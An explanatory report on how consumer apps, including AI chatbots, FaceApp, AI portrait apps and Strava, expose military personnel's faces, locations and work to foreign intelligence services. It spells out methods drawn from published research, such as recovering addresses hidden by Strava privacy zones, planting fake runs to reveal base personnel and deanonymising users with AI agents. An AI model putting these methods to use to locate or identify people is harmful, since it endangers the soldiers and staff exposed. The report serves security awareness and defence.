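# Consumer AI apps as a source of intelligence on military staff

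## How an app on a soldier's phone can inform a foreign intelligence service

Consumer apps on the phones of soldiers and defence officials collect faces, locations, contacts and, since chatbots became common, unfinished work. A foreign intelligence service with this material can learn who serves where, when a unit is preparing to move and which of its members might consider an offer of money. Very little of the material is secret. Armed forces treat this as a problem of operational security (OPSEC), which means preventing an adversary from piecing together plans or positions from unclassified details. *Operations security (OPSEC)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes what OPSEC protects as "generally unclassified evidence of the planning and execution of sensitive activities".

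Foreign intelligence services can use data from a soldier's phone for purposes ranging from recruitment to attack. In November 2025 Lt. Gen. Anthony Hale, then the US Army's intelligence chief, warned more than 1.1 million soldiers and civilians that foreign services were posing online as recruiters, consulting firms and think tanks. Hale said they were looking for people who wrote about money trouble or wanted a new job, according to *Army's Top Spy Warns of Growing Threat* (Lowe, 2025). He was referring to public posts, but abought record of someone's debts would serve the same purpose. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ron Wyden and 13 other members of Congress pointed out that an enemy who knows where troops gather can aim missiles, drones and roadside bombs there (Wyden, 2026).

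### What apps collect

Users give apps some data on purpose, such as a photograph for a face editor, a recorded run or a document for a chatbot to shorten. Anything a user types, says or uploads to a chatbot is called a prompt. Apps get other data through permissions, the phone settings that let an app read the location, open the camera or copy the address book. *Information Environment* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a hypothetical case in which a senior officer downloads a game for a child to play on the way to a conference. The game gains access to the phone's location, contacts, camera, microphone, text messages and storage.

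An app that can read a phone's address book also exposes people who never installed it. The FBI (2026) warned in a public notice about foreign-developed apps that if a user accepts the default permissions, the company may hold the names, phone numbers and home addresses of the user's contacts.

The most important identifier here is the advertising ID, a resettable number that a phone gives to apps so that advertisers can recognise the device. It contains no name, but it is the same in every app on the phone, so anyone who holds records from a weather app and a game can link the two.

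### Five routes from the phone to a foreign service

A single location record from an app can show that a sergeant's phone was at an army base gym at 6:10 on a Tuesday morning.

A state can compel a company to hand over the data its app collects. If a soldier's app keeps its records in China, Chinese national security law applies to them, and according to an FBI notice, this could give the Chinese government access. The same reasoning lies behind bans on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The notice cites no case in which China has used this power. Some apps' privacy policies state that the company stores users' data on servers in China for as long as it thinks necessary. Other apps come in a version that runs on the user's device, and queries to that version may never reach the company's servers.

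The foreign service can also buy the record from a data broker, a company that gathers personal data from apps and other sources and sells it. Brokers get some of their data from auctions for advertising space. When an app has a space to fill, an exchange offers it to many advertisers at once and sends them the phone's advertising ID, the time and, if location sharing is on, the phone's precise position. Even the bidders that lose the auction receive these details. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, set out its case against the broker Mobilewalla in *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024). According to the analysis, Mobilewalla kept details from auctions it had not won and sold clients coordinates paired with advertising IDs.

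In a 12-month study sponsored by the US Military Academy at West Point, the researcher Justin Sherman and his team tested how hard it is for a foreign buyer to get data on military staff from US brokers (Sherman 2023, *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel*). They approached brokers through two websites, one American and one with an Asian address and a base in Singapore. Sherman told the Senate that the team bought contact, financial and health data on thousands of identified active-duty personnel, for as little as 12 cents per person and with almost no vetting (Sherman 2025, *Protecting U.S. National Security and U.S. Personnel from Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*). Some of the data was narrowed to bases that house special forces. Sherman told the news site The Record that this was "kind of the floor" of what a foreign service could do, since spies can also use shell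 companies or steal data. A US Justice Department rule of January 2025 now restricts bulk sales to certain countries. Pentagon officials told GAO that it does not restrict sales to foreign buyers with no link to those countries, so those countries might still get the data through a middleman.

Sometimes a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to buy the data because it is already public. A soldier may share a workout publicly, or the app may do it by default, as Strava did when its public map of users' exercise showed people jogging around bases in Afghanistan. Families and press offices also publish information. When GAO investigators looked at what was public about an aircraft carrier, they found Navy announcements of port visits, websites with the ship's coordinates, and groups where sailors' relatives posted photographs and messages from those on board.

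A foreign intelligence service can also steal the record from any company that stores it. In 2017, the Chinese military hacked Equifax, a credit agency that also trades in personal data. Sherman lists the US government's personnel office and the Marriott hotel company among China's other sources of stolen records. The law firm Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* mentions a reported breach at the location broker Gravy Analytics in January 2025. A soldier cannot easily guard against this kind of theft because they have probably never heard of the company. Thieves can also steal data directly from the phone through apps that carry malware.

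Finally, the record can leave through code that the app's developer did not write. A software development kit (SDK) is ready-made code from another company that a developer builds into an app. SDKs handle advertising, logins, crash reports and much else, and they may send data to the companies that made them. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) links 99,722 apps to 246 SDKs and calls SDKs an "often hidden" layer. On Android, an SDK shares the permissions of the app that contains it, so a sergeant who lets a run-tracking app read the phone's location also lets the app's SDKs read it.

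Location can leak this way even without GPS. Wi-Fi routers seldom move and public databases list where they are, so a list of the routers near a phone is enough to place it in the gym. *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 SDKs that scan for Wi-Fi or Bluetooth signals, in 9,976 Android apps, and found that 86% of the apps collected at least one sensitive kind of data. About a fifth of the SDKs also tied the advertising ID to lasting identifiers, such as a number belonging to the device. Resetting the advertising ID then fails to protect the user, because the company can match the new ID to the old one. An SDK's maker is usually only an intermediate stop for the data, which a state can compel it to hand over, a broker can buy or a hacker can steal.

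### Pattern of life, and why harmless details add up

A single gym visit reveals little, but a year of visits helps establish a pattern of life, meaning the regular places, times and routes of a person or unit. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the method in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. An analyst looks for a phone that spends time on an American base, then checks whether it stays in military housing from ten at night to six in the morning. The phone's advertising ID has no name attached, but the home address can usually be linked to one.

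*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result on mobile phone records, in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people. An analyst still needs one outside fact, such as an address or a dated photograph, to name the person.

Details of different kinds can be combined in the same way. Suppose the sergeant's fitness app shows a gym visit at ten past six every weekday. A friend posts a photograph of the sergeant with the unit's nickname in the caption. In early March the sergeant asks a chatbot whether an airline will take two kitbags from Dallas to Warsaw on the 14th. None of these details is classified, and a security officer who saw only one of them would not be concerned. Together they give an analyst a person, a unit, a destination and a date. If thirty other phones that were regularly at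 the gym at that hour stop appearing there on the 14th, the analyst can also estimate the size of the group.

In this example, a foreign intelligence service with only one means of access would get only part of the information. The photograph is public and the gym visits may be for sale, but the question about kitbags is stored on the chatbot company's servers. The service would need a legal order, a theft or a carelessly chosen setting to obtain it.

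### What AI changes

AI apps give people a reason to share information that older apps did not request. A face editor needs a photo of a face, and a chatbot gives better help with a memo if the user provides the text. Users may also state in a prompt what they are doing, which an analyst would have to infer from location data.

AI makes it cheaper for a foreign intelligence service to search large amounts of data. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each had written. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them (67%). Nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are easier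 to find than people who hide it, so the rate for careful users would be lower. They also stress that the agent relied on clues a skilled investigator would have noticed. AI reduces the labour needed to identify someone, which matters most for the thousands of ordinary soldiers whom no foreign service would have paid an investigator to look up.

It is hard to say how far foreign services already work this way. Sherman cites a 2023 press report that American officials feared China would use AI to analyze the data it had stolen, but this is evidence of their fear, not that China has done so. The Pentagon is nevertheless preparing for the possibility. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan for phones that imitate real people to fool an enemy's AI.

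Several of the best-documented cases from 2018 to 2026 have little to do with AI. Strava's exercise records and the advertising data from phones in the Iran war came from location sensors and the advertising trade, and the concerns about apps marketed to American troops are mostly the same older ones about permissions and SDKs. If AI is used in these cases, it is used by whoever analyses the data. The face editors, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the newer assistants are themselves AI products.

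### Exposed, obtainable, obtained, harmful

News reports about a leak tend to mix up four questions that need separate answers: what the app exposed, who could get it, whether there is evidence that a hostile service did get it, and whether harm followed.

Outsiders can usually answer the first two questions. They can run an app on a test phone and record what it sends, as Girish and colleagues did, pose as a customer, as Sherman did, or read the privacy policy and the law of the country where the servers are. Evidence on the rest is scarcer. An intelligence service that buys data through a shell company or visits a public web page looks like any other buyer or visitor, and a company under a secret order has good reason to keep quiet. Counterintelligence officers may know more, but they seldom publish it. In April 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American forces in the Middle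 East, confirmed that adversaries were exploiting commercial location data. Congress asked for details, but Wyden wrote that the Pentagon had supplied none by late May.

*Foreign Policy* reported in 2020 that China had used stolen data to expose CIA officers in Africa and Europe, though a government can steal such data without using an app.

Harm is even harder to prove, because an attacker rarely depends on one source. A base that shows up in fitness data also shows up in satellite images, and people who live nearby know where it is, so a strike on it does not prove that the attacker used app data. A foreign service may also have looked at the data without leaving any public sign of it.

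### Government-issued and personal devices

The military can enforce its rules on a phone only to the extent that it controls the phone. It configures and controls government-issued devices, so administrators can block an app or change a setting on all of them at once. In memos attached to a letter from Wyden and Harrigan (2026) to the Pentagon's inspector general, the Army, the Air Force, the Navy Department and Special Operations Command confirm that they now disable the advertising ID on such devices. The Air Force took five days in July 2026 to do this on its Windows and Android devices.

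Commanders can forbid or restrict staff's personal devices, or give advice about them, but must rely on the owners to comply. CENTCOM (2026) does not prohibit personal smartphones in its region. It advises staff to turn off location features when they do not need them and to review their privacy settings, but warns that turning the features off does not always disable them fully. A rule that applies to a place can cover both government and personal devices. In 2018 the Pentagon banned location features on both in operational areas. Sherman calls that response "wholly inadequate" because data from around military sites stayed on the market for years afterwards. Wyden and Harrigan asked the inspector general to find out whether the data still for sale comes from personal phones.

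Government computers also expose data about their users. *Tracking The Trackers* (Master, Fox and colleagues, 2025), an Army Cyber Institute report, examined the 1,000 internet addresses that users of the Army's unclassified networks in the United States requested most often in February and March 2024. Of these, 212 existed only to collect data about users. The Army had exempted all 1,000 addresses from its protective browsing system, so the figure does not describe Army traffic as a whole. One of the trackers belonged to TikTok and another to Criteo, a French advertising company that specialises in recognising the same person on different devices. Criteo could in principle connect a soldier's work computer with the soldier's phone.

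Some activity falls outside the rules. A Pentagon memorandum bars staff from using personal email and messaging accounts for official business that involves controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but may not be released freely. GAO noted that the memorandum does not cover unofficial business on a personal phone, such as a hotel reservation for an official trip. In GAO's scenario of the officer at the conference, the officer's spouse posts a family photograph from the hotel lobby, with other military speakers in the background. The spouse is a civilian using a private phone, so the Pentagon can only ask for the spouse's cooperation.

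## FaceApp and AI portrait apps: what a face photograph gives away

In GAO's example, a spouse exposes other officers by posting a photograph of them. Users of FaceApp, a photo editor that makes a face look older or younger, sent photographs of their own faces directly to its Russian developer, Wireless Lab. The app's ageing filter became a craze in July 2019, and FaceApp had more than 100 million users by the end of that year, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI warns FaceApp is ‘potential counterintelligence threat’ from Russia*.

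### FaceApp in 2019

FaceApp did most of its editing on rented servers. The user picked a photograph, the app uploaded it, and software on the server altered the face and sent back the result. According to Fortune (2019), critics asked how long the company kept the pictures and doubted that users understood the process.

The US Air Force's OPSEC support team posted some of the app's terms on Facebook as a warning. Users granted the company an irrevocable worldwide licence to copy, alter and distribute their pictures together with their names or usernames. These terms determine what the company may lawfully do with a picture, but they matter less for espionage because a foreign intelligence service that can get into the servers does not need the user's permission.

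The American military advised troops to be cautious with the app but did not forbid them to use it, as Harkins (2019) reported in *US Troops Using Russia-Connected FaceApp Urged to Be Cautious*. US European Command asked service members and their families to be careful with social media apps on personal devices. A Marine spokeswoman, Capt. Karoline Foote, gave Marines and sailors similar advice about sending personal information or pictures to any online application. Rear Adm. Robert Durand, the Navy's vice chief of information, passed on a tweet by Nikki Haley, the former US ambassador to the United Nations, who wrote, without offering evidence, that users were giving the company all their contacts. The company told reporters that it uploaded only the photograph the user had chosen to edit, according to 9to5Mac, but that statement did not mention contacts.

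Advice to be careful did little to help soldiers who had already uploaded a photograph. Harkins noted that deleting the app did not remove pictures from the company's servers, and that users had to take several more steps to get them removed.

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked the FBI to investigate FaceApp. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2019), he also asked the FTC to consider whether Americans who used the app, "including government personnel and military service members", had adequate protection.

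### The FBI's reasoning and the company's reply

Jill Tyson, the FBI's assistant director for congressional affairs, replied to Schumer on 25 November 2019 that the bureau regarded any app developed in Russia, including FaceApp, as a "potential counterintelligence threat". CyberScoop's *FBI assesses Russian apps may be counterintelligence threat* quotes Tyson's three grounds: the data such an app collects, its privacy policy and terms of use, and the Russian government's legal means of accessing data inside Russia.

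The third ground was the most important to the argument. Russia's surveillance system, the System of Operative Search Measures, connects the FSB, the domestic security service, directly to internet providers' equipment. Tyson wrote that the FSB can therefore reach all communications and servers on Russian networks without asking the provider. A company with its servers in Russia might never learn that the FSB had copied its users' photographs.

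FaceApp replied that the photographs were not in Russia. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Goncharov, told Fortune that the company used Amazon's and Google's cloud services and deleted most pictures within 48 hours. According to *Russian Apps Are ‘a Potential Counterintelligence Threat,’ FBI Warns* (Brody, 2019), Tyson's letter cited the company's statement that the servers were in the United States, Singapore, Ireland and Australia. Goncharov also told the Washington Post that the Russian authorities would have no access to users' photographs.

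If FaceApp's account was accurate, much of the FBI's legal argument did not apply, because a photograph sent from a barracks in Texas to an American data centre does not cross a Russian network. But the company's developers worked in Russia, and Business Insider, drawing on a report in Forbes, wrote that they probably still had access to the data. Russian officials could put pressure on an engineer with access to the pictures, wherever the company stores them. This is an inference, and Tyson cited no instance of it. Tyson wrote that the FBI would act if it found evidence of foreign interference in American politics through the app, which suggests that it had found none.

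The promise to delete pictures was also vague. Will Strafach, a security researcher, objected that FaceApp said it deleted only "most" pictures and offered no proof, according to Snopes' *If You Used FaceApp, Do Russians Now Own All of Your Photographs?*. FaceApp's support team later said "all" in an email described in Republic World's *FaceApp claims 'storage encryption' out of nowhere*. Prompt deletion limits what a thief can later take from the servers, but it does little to stop someone who already has access from copying each picture as it arrives.

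The support team added that the stored pictures were "totally anonymous", but anyone with a face recognition system and a collection of named portraits can match a clear photograph of a face to a name.

### How a photograph leads to a name

A face recognition system first finds the face in a picture, then turns and crops the image so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the cropped image into a face template, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it on many photographs of the same people, so two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people usually do not.

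To put a name to a template, the operator needs other templates to compare it with. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) calls this collection a gallery and defines it as templates together with associated data, which may include identities. The system scores the similarity between the unknown face's template and every template in the gallery, then lists the people whose scores reach a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold returns fewer wrong people but misses more of the right ones. NIST points out that the score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person.

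A foreign intelligence service could take an unknown user's photograph from an app and search for the face in a gallery of stolen visa portraits. It could also add the photograph to its own gallery, labelled with the user's account details, and later compare it with a picture from a street camera, a border post or a pair of camera glasses.

The number of wrong names a search returns grows with the size of the gallery. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. ROC (2025), an American maker of face recognition software, reports its results in NIST's one-to-one tests at a false match rate of one in a million. Multiplying that rate by the number of people in the gallery gives the average number of strangers a search will return.

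| People in the gallery | Average number of wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

A search of a gallery of 10 million people gives an analyst about ten wrong candidates, plus the right person if the gallery contains them. If the analyst knows that the photograph comes from a base where 10,000 people serve, and has portraits of them all, a search of those portraits returns a wrong candidate about once in a hundred attempts. Location data can therefore make a face photograph much more useful.

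The system is more likely to confuse some pairs of strangers than others, but the calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to be confused. In one NIST test, an algorithm searched for women who were not in the gallery and wrongly returned a candidate about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. Part of the difference arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for error. A garrison made up largely of young men could likewise produce more false matches than a rate measured on a mixed population would suggest.

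One false match per million is also a loose setting for a large gallery, and good systems can work at much stricter settings. In NIST's July 2024 results, software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At that setting, only one in a thousand searches for an absent person returned a false candidate. In a gallery of 10 million, that result would require a false match rate of about one in ten billion.

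Accuracy has improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August 2026 that it had come first in NIST's test of searches through police portraits of 12 million people. It also said that its errors in matching visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Such searches are also fast. ROC's software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds.

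These tests use police, visa and border photographs, most of which show the subject facing the camera. A selfie taken for a portrait app is more like these photographs than a frame from a street camera is. In 2019 NIST attributed most of the remaining errors on good portraits to long-term ageing, facial injuries and poor image quality.

### The Philippine order and the ten photographs

Gilberto Teodoro Jr., the Philippine defence secretary, went further than the American military had in 2019. In a memorandum dated 14 October 2023, he directed staff to "refrain from using AI photo generator applications" and to take care when sharing information online. The order covered all defence personnel and the 163,000 members of the armed forces, according to The Star's *Philippine military ordered to stop using artificial intelligence apps* (2023).

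Teodoro was worried about a popular app that asked users for at least ten photographs of themselves and returned an enhanced portrait. His memorandum, quoted by ABS-CBN News, warns that someone could misuse the app to create fake profiles for identity theft, phishing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Teodoro did not name the app. Rappler pointed to EPIK, which at the time required 8 to 12 selfies and turned them into 1990s-style American yearbook portraits. Its maker, Snow Corporation, a subsidiary of the South Korean company Naver, had told NBC that EPIK did not store the selfies.

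Little is known about how the ministry enforced the order. The armed forces received it on 19 October, and their spokesman, Lt. Col. Enrico Gil Ileto, said they would "act on it". The ministry's spokesman, Arsenio Andolong, described the order more as a precaution. In Daily Tribune's *Gibo to DND, AFP* (2023), he said the risks had "not yet been established with certainty" and that the ministry expected staff to comply. Neither spokesman is reported to have mentioned a penalty or any way of checking private phones, and the ministry does not seem to have published anything about compliance since.

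Teodoro also wrote that the app created "a digital person that mimics how a real individual speaks and moves", which overstates what a yearbook app does. EPIK produced still pictures, and a set of selfies contains no recording of the user's voice. The warning about fake profiles is better founded. A developer can use a set of photographs to adapt an image generator to one face, then have it draw that person in any setting. The yearbook apps sold this as entertainment, but a foreign service could use it to fill a false account with pictures that exist nowhere else. A suspicious colleague who searched the web for the originals would find none.

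Ashley Acedillo, a former soldier and member of the Philippine Congress, was more worried about video. In BenarNews' *Philippines orders military personnel, defense staff to avoid AI apps*, Acedillo described a fake video of someone with access to confidential material as "a major concern". Many image tools can now produce a recognisable likeness from one photograph instead of ten.

Several photographs of the same person still help with recognition. They can show the face from different angles, with and without glasses, or in different years. The operator can store a template for each, and a new picture has to resemble only one of them. The extra templates also increase the chance of a false match. Checking a new picture against ten photographs of each of 10,000 people takes 100,000 comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, that gives an average of 0.1 false matches, instead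 of 0.01 with one photograph per person.

### What else is in the picture

A photograph file can carry metadata, which the camera records with the image, such as the time, the phone model and the coordinates where it was taken. Social networks commonly remove the coordinates before they show a picture to the public, but an app that receives the original file may get them. A selfie that a soldier takes in a barracks can therefore narrow a search from millions of people to one garrison.

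Bitdefender, a security company, lists uniforms, documents and screens among the things that people reveal in pictures they upload for AI caricatures. Many uniforms show a surname, a rank and a unit badge, so a viewer can identify the wearer without face recognition.

### Faces that are already public

Soldiers' faces are already all over social media, and people who wanted to exploit their pictures during the Iran war of 2026 do not seem to have needed a portrait app. The founder of The Homefront Sentinel, a group that tracks scams aimed at military families, told Task & Purpose that people were reusing images of soldiers whose deaths had been in the news. Other accounts posted AI-generated videos of emotional American soldiers, which PolitiFact examined.

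Armed forces have published much of this material themselves. In July 2026 the US Army began merging thousands of pages run by local units into a smaller network, partly to "reduce operational risk", according to the U.S. Army's *US Army optimizes digital footprint to enhance communication* (2026). The merger cannot remove copies of pictures that others have already made.

The objection therefore holds for an officer whose name and portrait are on an official website, because a foreign service can use that portrait to recognise them. An app is most useful to the service when it connects the face to information that the public picture lacks.

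A face photograph is most useful when it can be linked to a device. A broker's location records are tied to an advertising ID rather than a face, so a picture from a unit's page can't be matched to them directly. An app that collects both faces and advertising IDs lets whoever holds its data look up where the person in a selfie sleeps and works. CyberScoop noted that FaceApp's privacy policy also allowed it to obtain users' location.

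An account can also supply a name, particularly if the app has verified an email address or telephone number. EPIK charged 199 to 299 pesos for a set of yearbook pictures, and a payment is stronger evidence of identity than a username. But the app store usually keeps the card details, so the developer may not see them.

The photograph is also likely to be recent. Since ageing causes many of the remaining recognition errors, a selfie from last week works better for a search than a graduation portrait from ten years ago. For staff who keep their faces off the internet because of their work, the uploaded photograph may be the only clear picture an outsider could obtain.

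An uploaded photograph does not prove that the person in it owns the phone, since users can upload pictures of other people. A selfie in civilian clothes also does not show that its subject is a soldier. To find the troops among 100 million FaceApp users, an analyst would need visible uniforms, location records or a list of names from another source.

There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service, Russian or otherwise, has obtained photographs from FaceApp or EPIK, or used them against military staff. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, told Brody that such information "could be useful" to a government that wanted to target a user or someone in the user's social circle. The closest thing to a reported case is in Teodoro's memorandum, which mentions "a report of such a case" of misuse. Teodoro did not say who the victim was, which app was involved or whether a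 foreign state had a part in it. The evidence does justify caution about sending a photograph to these apps.

### The portrait trends of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, users of ChatGPT and similar tools began turning their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. In April, the cyber crime police of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu warned the public that criminals could misuse such platforms. The OECD's *Indian Cyber Crime Alerts Over Ghibli AI Art Misuse* (2025) classified such misuse as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but nobody had described an actual case.

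The next large trend revealed more about people's work. In February 2026, millions of users asked ChatGPT to draw a caricature of them and their job "based on everything you know about me" and posted the results on Instagram and LinkedIn (Underhill, 2026, *Viral AI Caricatures Highlight Shadow AI Dangers*). Regular users did not have to describe their job, because ChatGPT could draw on what it had stored from earlier conversations. Others supplied a photograph and details such as their duties and work clothes, according to *The dark side of those ‘cute’ AI-generated caricatures* (The New Daily, 2026).

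A caricature is a poor basis for a face template because it distorts the face. A foreign intelligence service would find more value in the desk, badge and work tools drawn around the face, and in the account that posted the image. The image also reveals that the person discusses work with ChatGPT. Underhill warned that this could lead attackers to break into the ChatGPT account, where they might find the conversations the drawing was based on. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT caricature trend highlights risks of oversharing with AI* describes how users can reduce this risk by turning off saved memories or using temporary chats.

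No armed force seems to have issued a public warning about either trend. The closest military rule is Taiwan's, which predates both. In February 2025 its defence ministry forbade military personnel to upload military or personal data to ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or any other generative AI service (Taipei Times, 2025). The ministry did not mention portraits, but a soldier's own photograph is personal data in the ordinary sense, so the rule appears to cover a selfie uploaded for a caricature.

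## Strava, 2018 to 2026: exercise records that show bases, ships and people

Strava, an American app for recording and sharing runs and rides, often publishes the name, place and time that an analyst needs to go with a soldier's selfie. A phone or watch logs its position by GPS, the user uploads the record, and Strava draws the route on a map with the date, distance and pace. The app has 195 million users, according to The Maritime Executive's *Fitness App Reveals Location of French Carrier Strike Group* (2026).

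### Heatmap, profiles and segments

Strava's global heatmap combines users' routes without their names and shows busier paths more brightly. Cycling Weekly's *Strava's global heatmap highlights locations of sensitive military bases through personnel's activities* reported that the version that caused trouble in 2018 contained one billion activities. *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns* (2026) reports that Strava now redraws the map every month from the previous twelve months of exercise. New bases can therefore appear on the map, and abandoned ones can fade.

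The heatmap reveals most where few civilians run. A soldier's laps of a London park are hard to pick out from thousands of other people's. In a Syrian desert, soldiers and aid workers may be the only people wearing fitness trackers, as Fortune (2018) pointed out, so almost any line on the map is probably theirs. Strava also sets the brightness of each spot partly by comparison with neighbouring areas, so a path with only a few dozen runners can look bright if hardly anyone exercises nearby.

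A public Strava profile shows the user's chosen name, often a photograph, and each public run with its date and starting time. An analyst who finds a sergeant's profile can use years of runs to see where the sergeant has served, where they spend their leave and what time they usually set out from the barracks.

Segments connect the anonymous heatmap to named profiles. A segment is a stretch of route with a leaderboard of the people who have covered it, and any Strava user can create one. *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide* (2019) describes how an attacker can exploit this without going near a base. The attacker picks a line on the heatmap, makes a file of coordinates that follows it, uploads the file as a run and creates a segment there. Strava then lists other users who have run the same stretch.

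### Hidden start and end zones

Strava lets users hide the part of a route near their home or workplace. In the usual design, the user enters an address and the app removes any part of a route's start or end that falls within a circle around that address. Two groups of researchers have shown how to recover the address.

Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018), in *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, collected 21 million public posts by 3 million Strava users over a month and found that 16.5% of the users had set up such zones. Strava offered five sizes at the time, with radii from an eighth to five eighths of a mile. A run that begins inside the circle seems to begin on its edge. If that visible starting point is (x₁, y₁), the hidden address (x, y) must satisfy

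(x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² = r²

where r is one of the five known radii. Two such points leave at most two possible addresses for each radius, and a third point usually settles the matter. The researchers' program solved the equations for pairs of points and chose the address on which the most points agreed. It found the hidden address of 84% of the people who used zones, and of 95.1% of those who exercised at least moderately often.

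The companies acknowledged the flaw and changed their zones. Some began to shift the circle by a random distance, so the address was no longer at its centre. Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) defeated this protection in *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* by using the distances the app still reported.

If a run covers 1.86 km but only 1.50 km appears on the map, the runner covered the other 360 metres inside the privacy zone. Strava's data also contained the distance already covered at each visible point. If that figure is 160 metres where the line begins, the run started 160 metres away by road, and few places on a street map fit. Runs that leave the zone in other directions supply more distances, and the researchers' program searched for the place that best fitted all of them.

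In a test on 1.4 million Strava activities, the program came within about 23 metres of the address for 85% of zones with a radius of 200 metres. It succeeded for 55% of zones with a radius of 1 km and 39% of those with a radius of 1.6 km, the largest Strava offered. It did better where there were fewer streets, so it would probably work well on a remote base with few roads.

Rounding every reported distance to about the nearest 500 metres would stop the attack, but people who use Strava to improve their best times by a few seconds would dislike it. The app Relive leaves the hidden stretch out of the total, which also works but gives runners a total shorter than the distance they ran. SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones* reports that the researchers told the companies about the leak, but it remained largely unresolved when the researchers were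 preparing to present it at a security conference.

Even if a privacy zone worked perfectly and hid the building where a soldier sleeps, any part of the route outside it would still show which base the soldier is on.

### Nathan Ruser and the Pentagon's rule

In January 2018, about two months after the heatmap became public, Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student who followed wars through online data, wrote on Twitter that "US Bases are clearly identifiable and mappable". Soldiers had jogged around the inside of their fences, so their routes traced the outlines of the bases. According to *Running Into Open Secrets*, GIJN's guide for investigative journalists, other analysts soon found traces of exercise at CIA compounds in Somalia, British bases in the Falklands and Italian bases in Djibouti.

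Reports differ on how much of this was secret. The Australian broadcaster SBS listed four bases in Iraq that stood out on the map, including Taji and Al-Asad, and reported that every base it showed was already public knowledge. Slayton (2026) writes in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* that the map revealed a previously unknown American base in Niger.

The map was probably more dangerous for what it showed about movement. Some lines appeared to follow troops outside their bases. *Strava fitness app reportedly reveals location of France aircraft carrier at sea* (De Ruiter, 2026) notes that attackers could have used these lines to plan bombings or ambushes. None of these reports describes an attack that relied on the map.

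The Pentagon responded on 3 August 2018 with a memorandum from Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary. The memorandum, the US Department of Defense's *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services* (2018), prohibits staff from using location features on government-issued and personal devices "while in locations designated as operational areas". A soldier may still wear a smartwatch with its location features off, although people often remember the memorandum as a ban on fitness trackers.

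*Pentagon Bars Troops from Using GPS-Tracking Devices While Deployed* (2018) reports that a Pentagon spokeswoman, Maj. Audricia Harris, described operational areas as places where troops are present for a specific mission, such as the campaign against Islamic State. Regional commanders can make exceptions to the ban in these areas, allowing location features on personal devices after a survey of the threats to operational security, and on government devices if a mission requires them.

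Everywhere else, Shanahan left the decision to the armed services and local commanders, who had to provide training and guidance in proportion to the risk. Recording a run at a base in Virginia or Germany therefore broke no Pentagon-wide rule. The memorandum applies only to the department's personnel and does not mention their families or contractors' employees.

### Faked runs at Israeli bases and StravaLeaks

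Reporters and researchers soon went from studying the heatmap to identifying individuals. In 2020 Nick Waters of the investigative group Bellingcat identified 14 members of the SAS, the British special forces regiment, at their base in Hereford.

In 2022 the Israeli organisation FakeReporter revealed that planted segments had exposed 100 people at six secret Israeli bases. They included staff of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, according to the5krunner's *Strava* (2026), a post on a sports technology blog. The post adds that the method worked even on users with private accounts.

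In October 2024, a Strava user called "Kevin D", who claimed to be from Texas, posted about 60 runs at 30 Israeli military bases in four days. The runs were fake, but placing them inside the bases let Kevin D see the profiles and routes of people who really exercised there, unless they had turned on the strictest privacy options. Omer Benjakob, a reporter at the newspaper Haaretz, alerted the Israeli military, but neither Haaretz nor the military could work out who was behind the account. It belonged to two journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde, Sébastien Bourdon and Antoine Schirer, who revealed themselves after publishing their own investigation.

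If the person behind the Kevin D account had been working for a foreign intelligence service, the Israelis might never have identified them. The account was also unusually conspicuous because it showed runs at 30 bases in less than a week. A more patient spy could spread such runs over a year and several accounts.

Bourdon and Schirer used the same method for *StravaLeaks*, their 2024 series about the bodyguards of world leaders. To find the team that protects Emmanuel Macron, the French president, they began with his weekend house, where hardly anyone else would run, because central Paris was too crowded. They logged a fake run there and looked at which other profiles appeared, then wrote a program to map every run on those profiles. If a runner's trips matched the president's, they searched for photographs of the two together. They also examined 150 profiles from the US Secret Service's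 training ground in Maryland and identified 26 people who guarded President Joe Biden.

Bodyguards often travel ahead of the leader they protect. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out that some of them started and finished their runs at the hotel where the leader was going to stay, so their Strava profiles revealed the address before the leader arrived.

The reporters could not identify the German chancellor's bodyguards because they found no isolated house or training ground where only bodyguards would run. The method works well on military bases because the fence keeps most other runners out.

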